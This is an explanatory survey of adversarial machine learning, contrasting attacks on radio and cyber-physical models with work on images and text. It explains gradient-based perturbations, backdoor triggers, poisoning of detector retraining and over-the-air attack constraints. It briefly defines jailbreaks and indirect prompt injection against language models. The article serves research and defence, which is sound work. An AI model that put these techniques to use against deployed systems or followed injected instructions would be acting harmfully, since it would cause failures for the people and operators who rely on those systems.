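# Security of machine learning in wireless and cyber-physical systems compared with images and text

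## Background: attacks on learned models, and where radios and control systems use them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In its best-known results, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier names the wrong object. Later work moved towards language models. Radios, industrial plants, power grids and vehicles also run learned models, but an attacker there usually has no file to edit and must reach the model through the physical world, by transmitting a signal or disturbing a sensor.

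### Kinds of attack

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired ones. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and the model handles new inputs.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model errs. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation if it is small and the attacker has computed it to cause the error. A poisoning attack happens during training and corrupts the training data or, for a model that learns from rewards, the rewards. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and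 presents it later. In the first backdoor attack that NIST describes, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked. A backdoored model can still classify images without the patch accurately, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to detect the backdoor.

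Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Researchers call the cases in between grey-box. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but according to NIST, the main reason to study them is that they test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by training a surrogate model that imitates the target and computing the perturbation on the surrogate. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. An attacker who does not know the current input can use a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation designed to work on many inputs, including ones the attacker has not seen.

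### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Write z for the model's input, c for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The standard attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(z + δ, c) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the change that makes the model most wrong, among all changes no larger than ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated this as half of a larger problem, in which the defender picks the parameters that keep the worst achievable loss low. The double bars stand for a measure of size. Image research often uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Wireless research usually uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, as *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) notes. The ℓ2 norm suits radio because its square is the energy of the perturbation,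 which the transmitter has to supply. Some studies instead look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer.

No formula gives the maximum for a neural network. A white-box attacker can, however, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking a single step:

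δ = ε · sign(gradient of L at z)

The attack changes every input number by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The change is not tiny, but people can still read the digits.

Their explanation for why it works uses only a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of size 0.1 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the total by about 0.03. So a perturbation designed for the model can change its output far more than noise of equal strength, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. The argument applies to radio samples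 as well as to pixels.

A neural network is only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short ones. The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the limit, computes the gradient, takes a small step that raises the loss, and checks the size. If the perturbation has grown too large, the attacker replaces it with the nearest permitted one, which under the ℓ2 norm means scaling it back to length ε. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

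Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from the networks they tested that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they did not prove it. If a model's gradients do not carry useful information, the procedure can fail and make the model look more robust than it is, a problem called gradient masking.

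Attacks on text need different methods because words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts. An attacker on a text classifier may substitute words that keep the meaning for a human reader but change the model's answer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the restrictions on what a language model may produce. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its developer's instructions and untrusted text into one input. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read. Radio research still uses small, bounded perturbations, but Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that text attacks such as these have largely abandoned them.

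### A radio link

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a carrier wave. To describe the wave at any moment, a receiver needs two numbers, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q, which are the strengths of two components a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1. The number's magnitude is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the phase. A received signal is a sequence of these complex samples, and many learned radio components take them directly as input.

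A modulation scheme defines which complex values represent which bits. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two phases and carries one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases and carries two bits, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase and carries four bits.

Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). A power ratio R is 10 · log₁₀ R decibels, so 20 dB is a factor of 100, 0 dB means equal powers, and −20 dB is a factor of 1/100. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the noise power, usually given in decibels.

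On its way from transmitter to receiver, a signal weakens, arrives late, reflects off walls and vehicles, and shifts in phase. Engineers call the combined effect the channel. Over a narrow band of frequencies, the channel multiplies the signal by a single complex number, h. To find h, the transmitter sends pilots, which are symbols already stored in the receiver. If the pilot was 1 and the receiver receives 0.5j, the channel has halved the amplitude and turned the phase by 90 degrees. The receiver can then reverse both changes in the data that follows. Its estimate of h is called the channel state information, or CSI. The estimate is never exact, because noise and any other transmission that arrives during the pilot also affect it.

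With an attacker on the air, the receiver hears

y = h x + g d + n

where x is the legitimate signal, d is the attacker's signal, h and g are the channels each passes through, and n is noise. Without the attacker, a model at the receiver would see h x + n, which takes the place of z in the optimisation above. The perturbation δ is g d. The attacker chooses d but not g, and most of what separates an over-the-air attack from a digital one, in which the attacker alters the model's input numbers directly, follows from that.

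Three papers on computed attacks against radio models keep different parts of this equation. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, keep all of it, including the attacker's own channel to the receiver, and limit the attacker's transmit power. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, keep h but add the perturbation at the receiver's antennas with no channel of its own, and they state that their results therefore do not amount to a realisable over-the-air attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) drops both channels and adds signal, noise and perturbation together.

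White-box attackers in this field can also have quite different amounts of knowledge, because neither the transmitted signal nor the state of the channel is part of the model. Kim and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the classifier, the exact input at the receiver and the channel g, and relax these assumptions in later experiments. Saini and colleagues' strongest attacker knows the receiver's parameters and the current value of h.

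The usual measure of an attack's strength is the perturbation-to-signal ratio, given in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) as 10 · log₁₀(perturbation power / signal power). It makes most sense to compare the two at the receiver, using the received perturbation g d and the received signal h x. But studies use different reference powers, so −20 dB in one may not match −20 dB in another. Saini and colleagues, for example, measure against an average transmitted power of one unit per symbol and leave out noise.

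Plain jamming is a baseline for judging attacks on learned models in radios. A jammer transmits interference to block reception, which works even on radios with no learned parts. If a computed perturbation does no more harm than random noise of the same power, the attacker has gained nothing from knowing about the model.

### Learned components in radios

The most studied target is the modulation classifier, which identifies the modulation scheme of an unknown signal, either for surveillance or so that the receiver can decode it. Older systems used features designed by experts, while a neural network can learn its own from raw samples. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes modulation classification as one of the most mature uses of machine learning in radio, with products already on the market. The classifier that Kim and colleagues attack is small by current standards,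 with four layers, an input of 128 complex samples, and eleven possible schemes.

The general definitions apply easily to modulation classifiers. A targeted evasion attack makes the classifier report a particular wrong scheme, such as BPSK for a QPSK signal, while an untargeted attack makes it report any wrong scheme. A backdoor trigger can be a phase shift that the attacker adds to some of the training signals. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) also reviews work in which the legitimate transmitter perturbs its own signal as a defense, so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails but the intended receiver can still decode the message.

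Device fingerprinting identifies which device sent a signal. Amplifiers and other parts differ slightly even between two radios of the same model made side by side, and a neural network can learn to recognise the traces these differences leave in the signal. According to Wong and colleagues, cheap devices are easier to tell apart than military transmitters because better hardware distorts the signal less. If a fingerprint is used to check a device's identity, an evasion attack becomes a form of impersonation.

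In Wi-Fi sensing, a model can infer a person's presence, movement or position from CSI, which changes as the person moves through a room and alters the signal's reflections. Wong and colleagues cite work that uses CSI to locate a device to within centimetres. A false channel estimate can therefore cause the model to infer the wrong presence, movement or position.

A neural receiver sits in the main path of the data. A conventional receiver estimates the channel, corrects for it, and converts each corrected symbol into bits, in separate hand-designed steps. A neural receiver does all three jointly. In the systems that Saini and colleagues study, the input is a grid of 14 time slots by 128 frequencies at two antennas, 3,584 complex numbers in all. The network outputs a log-likelihood ratio for each bit, a number whose sign gives the more likely value and whose size gives the confidence. A conventional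 error-correcting decoder then repairs what mistakes it can, so an attacker may flip many bits at the network's output without spoiling a single block. The damage that matters is therefore the block error rate, the share of data blocks still wrong after decoding.

End-to-end learned links also replace the transmitter's processing. One network turns a message into a signal, another turns the received signal back into a message, and designers train the two together through a model of the channel. In effect, the networks learn their own modulation and coding. *Way to Build Native AI-driven 6G Air Interface* (2025) discusses such models for 6G and lists adversarial perturbations among their risks.

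Other learned components control what the radio does. A spectrum-access controller picks a free frequency, a power controller sets how strongly to transmit, and a beam controller chooses the direction in which an antenna array concentrates its energy. Some of these are predictors trained to reproduce the answers of a slower conventional algorithm, while others learn by trial and error.

### Reinforcement learning and control loops

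Reinforcement learning is the usual method for learning by trial and error. At each step the learner observes a state s, chooses an action a, and receives a reward r together with a new state s′. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Future rewards are generally discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

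For a radio looking for free spectrum, the state might be the recent activity on ten frequencies and the action a choice among them, or silence. The reward could be 1 for a delivered packet and −1 for a collision. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards

r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′)

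and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the estimates or the policy itself.

Evasion here means feeding the trained policy a false observation, and poisoning means corrupting the observations or rewards it learns from. A radio attacker can also change the environment itself. Jamming the chosen frequency causes a real collision and lowers the reward without falsifying any data in the system.

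A radio controller of this kind works in a loop, as does every cyber-physical system, in which software senses and acts on a physical process. Sensors measure the process, a controller decides what to do, and actuators such as valves, motors or brakes carry out the decision. The sensors then measure how the process responded, and the cycle repeats, sometimes many times a second. A controller's error therefore changes what its sensors measure next, unlike an image classifier's error, which doesn't affect the next photograph.

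For example, suppose a controller opens and closes a water tank's outlet to hold the level at 50 centimetres, and an attacker adds 5 centimetres to every sensor reading. The controller receives a reading of 55 and drains the tank until the sensor reads 50, when the true level is 45. After that, every reading looks normal. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) identifies a similar risk in radio networks, where corrupted sensing can lead to faulty decisions about beams and scheduling.

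A learned model can also work outside the control loop, as a detector that monitors measurements for signs of an attack. Plant behavior drifts as equipment ages, so operators often retrain these detectors on data from normal operation. NIST describes how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack.

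## What counts of the literature show, and why images and text came first

Research on attacks against learned models started with spam filters. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming gave a talk at the MIT Spam Conference on how to beat an adaptive filter. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the talk as an example of the field's early problems. Images came later. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) dates the field's popularity to a 2013 result by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that neural networks misclassify inputs very similar to ones they get right. Another 2013 paper, by Biggio and colleagues, is first on the reading list of the security researcher Carlini (2018). It used handwritten digits as an illustration, but its main experiment was on a detector of malicious PDF files,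 so images were not the obvious target from the start.

### What researchers have counted

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, counted papers as a by-product of building a tool that ranks the attack risks of a given system. To get data on how often attacks succeed, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards, kept those from selected conferences and journals, and used a language model to extract a record of each attack. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset, and cybersecurity, which includes attacks on malware detectors, accounts for 21%. Vision papers began to rise sharply in 2017 and peaked in 2021. Over that period, they outnumbered cybersecurity papers three to one and language papers ten to one.

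When the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand, the extraction had an average accuracy score of 0.8. Its errors are a reason to distrust small differences in the dataset, such as 52% white-box attacks against 48% black-box, but they could hardly produce a ratio of ten to one.

The search terms matter more here. Most of the queries combine a type of attack with one of seven fields: cybersecurity, language, computer vision, networks, speech, healthcare and finance. None of them includes radio, wireless or control. The accepted venues include five computer-vision conferences and five communications journals and magazines, but no communications conferences. *IEEE Transactions on Wireless Communications*, which published Kim and colleagues' paper on channel-aware attacks, is not on the list. A radio paper could enter the dataset only if it appeared in an accepted venue and a general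 query or one about networks found it. The 56% is therefore a share of the papers this search could find, and the dataset cannot be used to estimate radio's share.

Apruzzese and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and read the papers themselves. They started from the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, picked out 131 candidates, and kept 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two authors reviewed each paper independently. Of the 88, 63% used images in their evaluations and only 5% used malware, phishing or intrusion detection, which is surprisingly low for security conferences.

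The share of papers on images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, but their number rose slightly, from about 18 to about 20, as the yearly total grew from 23 papers to 41. Most of the growth came from audio and from newer subjects such as graphs and games.

Only one of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues list attacks wireless systems. That paper, by Bahramali and colleagues in 2021, appears under "Network". Vehicles appear slightly more often than the categories suggest. Nassi and colleagues attacked the object detectors in commercial cars, and Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driving system. Both attacks go through a camera, so they fall under images in a count by data type.

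Only 20% of the 88 papers included experiments on a machine-learning system in real use, under a fairly loose definition that counted widely used models such as the object detector YOLO. In the other papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, usually on public benchmark data.

Carlini's own list gives a better idea of the field's size. In November 2019, Carlini said there were over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. That is roughly 2,000 new papers a year. By 1 September 2026, the continuation had added 2,806 more, all from the preprint server arXiv.

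The continuation relies on a classifier that Waseda University trained on Carlini's list. It scores each new paper by the words it uses and keeps those that score at least 40%. In a test on papers left out of the training, it ranked a random listed paper above a random unlisted one 99.8% of the time. The continuation therefore closely follows Carlini's selection, but it also reflects his idea of the subject. A radio paper that describes its attack in communications engineering terms may score too low, and a journal paper with no preprint cannot appear at all.

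Waseda University keeps a separate list of papers on the security of AI in physical systems. The list goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by target into autonomous driving, drones, robotics and embodied AI (models that act through a body such as a robot's). Waseda describes the subject as cyber-physical systems in general, but the list is mostly about machines that move, and its categories leave out industrial plants, power grids and radios.

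### The turn to language models

Language papers were a tenth as common as vision papers between 2017 and 2021. In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that the field's focus had shifted to language models and other generative models. Their position paper gives no counts, but recent titles at least partly support the claim. Waseda University's list of 226 papers for August 2026 includes work on jailbreaks, prompt injection, and planting false documents for a language model to retrieve. It also includes many papers on images, including images that mislead robots. The highest-scoring papers mostly deal with older kinds of attack, while those on jailbreaks and prompt injection tend to score lower. A classifier trained on the older literature would be expected to produce this pattern, so the 40% cut-off may exclude more of the new work than of the old.

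Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made progress harder to measure. In the classic image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the model must choose from a fixed set of classes, and researchers measure its accuracy. An attacker on a language model may usually write anything, and success means getting a harmful answer, though people disagree about what is harmful. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, but its judgments can be wrong, and an attack may fool it as well. Gradients help less with text, and as of 2025 people still found more serious failures by hand than automated methods did. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat an experiment.

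Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that the new problems are messy because they are real security problems, while the pixel problem was always a toy. They accept that a demonstration on an ill-defined problem can be worthwhile if the danger is clear and immediate. But they point out that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for the vaguer ones if researchers can't make progress on it.

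The move to language models is a useful test of why images came first. Researchers turned to these models even though they offered few of the conveniences that had made images attractive.

### Why images came first

People usually explain the dominance of images by some combination of free data, easily edited inputs, an agreed limit on the attacker, visible errors, public interfaces and mass deployment. Images had all of these, so the history of image research can't show which of them mattered. Text and speech are more informative because they had only some.

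Free data clearly helped research on images start early. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the image papers of 2019 typically used well-known datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. MNIST has 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the more common of the two CIFAR sets, has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Anyone can download them, train a decent classifier on an ordinary computer, and compare a new attack with earlier ones on the same pictures. Of all 88 papers, 80% used benchmarks in their experiments.

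Pretrained models also helped, though they may have affected the choice of attack more than the number of papers. Shapira and colleagues found that about 55% of attacks in vision and in speech were white-box, while up to 60% of attacks on networks were black-box. They suggest the reason is that models and datasets are easier to get in vision and speech. This may be right, but speech has far fewer papers than vision despite the same share of white-box attacks. If each publication is counted once, speech, language, networks and everything else outside vision and cybersecurity together make up 23% of the literature.

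Ease of editing explains only part of why images came first. An image is an array of numbers that a researcher can change on a laptop, but a sentence is even easier to change, and language papers were still rare before 2021. Images can also change by tiny amounts, which the gradient methods of the previous section need. Recorded radio samples can too, and researchers can also edit them on a laptop, so these advantages do little to explain why radio has fewer papers. Ease of editing does favour digital attacks over physical ones in every field, including radio. Shapira and colleagues found that digital attacks also succeed more often than physical ones in every field they covered. As they had expected, they found no physical attacks on text.

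The agreed limit on pixel changes has better support as a cause. It let researchers report one number that readers could rank against earlier ones. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within the limit as necessary for security but not sufficient, and useful for comparing methods. Radio has the perturbation-to-signal ratio, but as the previous section explained, studies measure it against different reference powers, so their results are harder to rank. Text had no equivalent limit, yet work on language models still grew, so an agreed limit can't be essential to a field's growth.

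The effect of visible errors is harder to assess because nobody has measured how they influence what researchers choose to study, but they do make some kinds of research possible. Apruzzese and colleagues took 9,174 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Two of them looked at screenshots of about half the pages, stopping when they had found 100 on which someone might have tried to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a logo or leaving out the company's name. The researchers concluded that the attackers had probably not computed gradients, though they could not prove it. A similar search through radio recordings would be much harder. Most people cannot interpret a plot of I and Q samples, and even an expert may not know the correct output without a record of what the transmitter sent.

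Public access seems to matter a great deal. Two of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed calculated that attacking commercial models through their paid interfaces cost a few dollars. Outsiders can't query some other systems at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people it affects can't see how it operates and may get feedback late or not at all. One of their examples is a network manager that allocates bandwidth, much like the learned radio controllers described earlier. None of the papers they reviewed attacked a real invisible system. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to confidentiality agreements, which make such systems hard for researchers to use.

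Mass deployment alone is not enough to attract security research either. Spam filters and machine translation served huge numbers of people well before 2021, and anyone could query Google Translate for free, yet vision papers outnumbered language papers ten to one. Chat assistants, which reached the general public in late 2022, combined mass use with open access and answers that could embarrass the company running them or help a criminal.

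The comparisons suggest that a field can attract this research in more than one way. Experiments on images were cheap to run and gave clear scores, even when the models had little practical importance. Language models were important targets that anyone could reach, even though the scoring was poor. Learned radio components offered cheap experiments and clear scores to a lesser degree, and almost no important targets that were easy to reach. This explanation fits the counts, but no one has tested it directly, for example by asking researchers why they chose their subjects.

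### What radio work costs

Good wireless data is scarce partly because it is hard to label. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but labeling a recording of radio signals requires knowing what each transmitter was sending, so researchers usually have to run the transmitters themselves. The recording also depends on the receiver, the antenna, the room and the other signals in the band, so a model that works well on one team's data may fail on another's.

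Many researchers use synthetic signals instead. Kim and colleagues took their 128-sample inputs and eleven modulation schemes from RadioML 2016.10A, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals at twenty signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to +18 dB. DeepSig, which distributes the dataset, warns that its early datasets contain known errors and urges researchers to generate their own data or record real signals.

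Some of the difficulties make it harder to measure an attack's effect. At −20 dB a classifier can do little better than guess, so an average over all noise levels mixes the attacker's successes with errors that would have happened anyway. Three of the eleven schemes are analogue and carry recorded speech. Two of these, double-sideband AM and wideband FM, look almost alike during pauses in the speech. Classifiers often confuse them even without an attack, so an attack that turns one into the other achieves little. On MNIST, by contrast, a good classifier gets about 99% of the test digits right, so nearly every error under attack is due to the attacker.

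Hardware is less of an obstacle than it used to be. A software-defined radio, which can send and receive almost any waveform under a computer's control, costs from a few hundred dollars to many thousands. The low end of that range is comparable with the cost of equipment for physical attacks on cameras. Lovisotto and colleagues fooled object detectors by projecting light, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that some of the projectors sold for a few hundred dollars. But a radio experiment may also need several devices with closely matched timing and frequency, and someone who can tell a successful attack from a badly tuned receiver.

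Wireless researchers face legal restrictions that image researchers do not. In the United States, for example, federal law forbids wilful interference with licensed radio communications and bans the operation of jammers. A team that wants to test an attack can connect its radios by cable, work in a shielded room, or apply for an experimental licence. Cables and shielding keep the signals from reaching other people, but they also remove some of the reflections and competing traffic that make the real channel difficult.

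Speech is the nearest comparison for judging how much these difficulties matter, because an attack through a loudspeaker also has to survive a physical channel and requires specialist knowledge. Chen and colleagues, in a paper reviewed by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that no existing white-box gradient method could be used directly on speech recognition. Yet audio went from a neglected subject at the security conferences in 2019 to a prominent one in 2021. Shapira and colleagues found that 14.5% of the attacks on speech systems were physical, a share they single out as notable.

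So difficult physics and the need for expertise do not by themselves keep a field small. Speech researchers had some advantages, though. Laptops already have microphones and loudspeakers, playing a sound needs no licence, and commercial speech recognisers are open to the public. Two of the 2021 papers tested their attacks on human listeners. Data, the law and access to real targets therefore look like the more serious barriers for radio, although a comparison between two fields can't prove this.

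### Paper counts and risk

The number of papers on a subject depends largely on how easy they are to write and where they can appear. The risk depends on who can reach a system, what they would gain, and how much damage an error does, so there is no reason to expect the two to match. They did not match in the case of the phishing pages. Researchers had published thousands of papers on attacks against learned models, many of them about gradient methods, but the people trying to get past the detector seem to have blurred logos. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

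The opposite mismatch is just as possible for radio, which has few papers even though an error can interrupt service for many people. Shapira and colleagues did not treat telecommunications as safe, and two of the six systems they tried their tool on were telecommunications systems.

A thin literature can also distort a risk assessment. To estimate an attack's chance of success, their tool searches for records of the same attack on a similar system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight. For a radio model with few close matches, much of the estimate may come from experiments on other kinds of model. The mix of attacks in the records may also be wrong for radio systems. Over 80% of the records are of integrity attacks, which make a model give wrong outputs, and only 4% are of availability attacks, which make it slow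 or useless. The availability share is 14% among attacks on networks, and loss of service is often the main worry for a radio link.

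## How transmitting over the air changes the attacker's problem

Radio attackers usually know less about their target than people who attack image classifiers do, and they have less control over its input. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, set out four differences. One of their examples is a band that 5G networks share with radar. A neural network classifies the band as busy or idle, and the 5G base station may transmit only when it is idle.

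The attacker doesn't see the model's exact input, because an antenna elsewhere receives the same transmissions through different channels and with different interference. The attacker doesn't see the output either, because the answer "busy" or "idle" stays inside the network, and an outsider has to infer it from what the base station does next. The attacker can change the input only by transmitting a signal, which passes through a channel and adds to whatever else the receiver picks up. The attacker may also have different features to work from. For example, the target may use raw I and Q samples while the attacker's equipment measures only received power.

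An attacker who targets an image classifier through a public interface has none of these problems, because they can submit any picture and read the answer. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Hacking the Waveform* that a radio classifier receives the attacker's signal after the channel has changed it, while an image classifier receives the altered picture exactly as the attacker made it.

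These differences make it harder, though not impossible, to train a surrogate model. Attackers usually do this by submitting inputs to the target and recording its answers. Sagduyu and colleagues' attacker instead listens for acknowledgements, the short messages by which a receiver confirms that data has arrived. In their simulation, the target used 200 readings of received power to classify the band as idle or busy. The surrogate used 400 of the attacker's own readings to predict whether an acknowledgement would follow. It correctly predicted every acknowledgement and misjudged 4.8% of the cases without one. The surrogate therefore predicted the event the attacker cared about without copying the target's function. The simulated geometry favoured the attacker, who was 1,010 metres from the radar, while the base station was 1,000 metres from it.

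An attack can also fail if the target model uses different features from the model the attack was designed against. Adesina and colleagues cite work in which perturbations computed against models that use time-domain samples did not necessarily fool models that use the signal's frequency content.

The number of differences that apply depends on where the perturbation enters. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes three positions. An attacker with direct access has broken into the receiver and changes the model's input digitally. In self-protection, the attacker perturbs its own transmission to mislead an eavesdropper. It knows the data and can time the perturbation perfectly, but it doesn't control the eavesdropper's channel. An attacker with a separate transmitter doesn't know the data or the timing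 of the signal it is attacking, and its perturbation reaches the receiver through a different channel. Most of what follows is about this third case.

### Why a designed signal can beat noise

Suppose for now that the attacker fully controls g d, their signal as it reaches the receiver, within a power limit. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to a radio input, shows how much designing that signal helps the attacker.

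The modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked takes 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers. Imagine a linear classifier that computes its score from the same input. If w is the list of weights and δ the perturbation, the score changes by

w · δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. A designed perturbation points along w, so cos θ is 1. Random noise points in a random direction, and in 256 dimensions the cosine of a random angle averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√256, or 1/16. The designed perturbation therefore moves the score 16 times as far as typical noise of the same size. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same typical effect.

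*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves more generally that, for linear classifiers, if the attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest perturbation that works is longer than the best unrestricted one by a factor of about √(d/m). An attacker restricted to 1% of the directions needs about 10 times the amplitude, which is still far less than noise needs when d is large.

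Radio equipment imposes restrictions of this kind. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) use an attacker with one antenna against receivers with several. The attacker chooses one number per frequency, but the receiver's model uses one per frequency from each antenna, so against four antennas the attacker controls a quarter of the dimensions. If these behaved like a random quarter, then by the formula the attacker would need twice the amplitude, or 6 dB more power, and 12 dB more against sixteen antennas. The calculation is rough, but the researchers did find that they needed more power against sixteen antennas, and they raised the limit on the perturbation's amplitude from 20% to 50% of the legitimate signal's.

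Measured gaps between designed perturbations and noise are smaller than the simple formula suggests. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs is at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to designed perturbations, whereas the formula gives √2,500, or 50. One reason is that the 15 refers to noise strong enough to change 1% of the answers, and the most effective 1% of random directions can change an answer at much lower strength than typical ones.

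Flowers and colleagues attacked a neural network that classifies modulation, with direct access to its input. A perturbation computed in a single gradient step, with a tenth of the signal's power, pushed the classifier's accuracy below that of random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. They also trained three copies of a classifier, one each on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The copy with the longest input was the most accurate without an attack, but the least accurate once the perturbation had more than about 3% of the signal's power. This fits the linear argument that an attacker can do more damage when there are more inputs to perturb.

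The 8 dB figure compares the attack with random noise, the baseline described earlier. Over the air, the comparison is fair only if both signals pass through the same channel and arrive with the same power.

Studies match the noise to the attack in different ways. Sadeghi and Larsson give the noise the same power as the perturbation. Liu and colleagues cap the largest value of both at the same limit, but a perturbation that stays close to that limit has more average power than noise that only occasionally reaches it. Part of the perturbation's advantage over noise could therefore come from its greater power.

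### Phase, frequency and timing

A real attacker can't make g d anything they like, because they have to know g to choose the right d. Suppose the attacker has computed the ideal perturbation but doesn't know how far the channel will turn its phase. Call the unknown turn p. Every complex sample then arrives rotated by the angle p. Only a fraction cos p of its length still points in the intended direction, and the rest points at right angles to it, where it has no first-order effect on the loss. So

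first-order effect = cos p × (effect at the intended phase)

A phase error of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the perturbation's effect, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none. At 180 degrees the effect reverses, and the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer. The average effect over all possible phases is zero.

The average is somewhat misleading, though, because a third of all phases lie within 60 degrees of the intended one, so an attacker who transmits repeatedly will often get at least half the effect. The result also depends on the model's task. Pushing a position estimate in the opposite direction, for example, still makes it wrong. The formula also covers only the first-order effect, and a neural network's response to a larger perturbation includes higher-order terms that need not cancel.

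A phase rotation doesn't weaken noise, because random noise is still random after it is rotated. So a designed perturbation loses its advantage over jamming as the attacker's knowledge of the phase gets worse. Kim and colleagues found in simulation that a perturbation designed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect at low power. In Liu and colleagues' tests with real transmitters, a similar perturbation did about as much harm as Gaussian noise.

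Even if the attacker's signal starts with the right phase, it will drift, because each radio has its own oscillator and no two run at exactly the same frequency. If the attacker's carrier frequency differs from the legitimate transmitter's by 1 kHz, their relative phase makes 1,000 full turns a second, so it is off by 90 degrees after a quarter of a millisecond. For a 5 GHz carrier, 1 kHz is an error of 0.2 parts per million, and ordinary oscillators are often tens of times worse.

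How much a frequency offset rotates the phase within a single input depends on how long the input lasts. At a million samples a second, 128 samples last 0.128 milliseconds, and a 1 kHz offset rotates the phase by 46 degrees in that time. At 20 million samples a second, the same offset rotates it by about 2 degrees over 128 samples, so the phase is nearly constant during each input, though it still differs from one input to the next.

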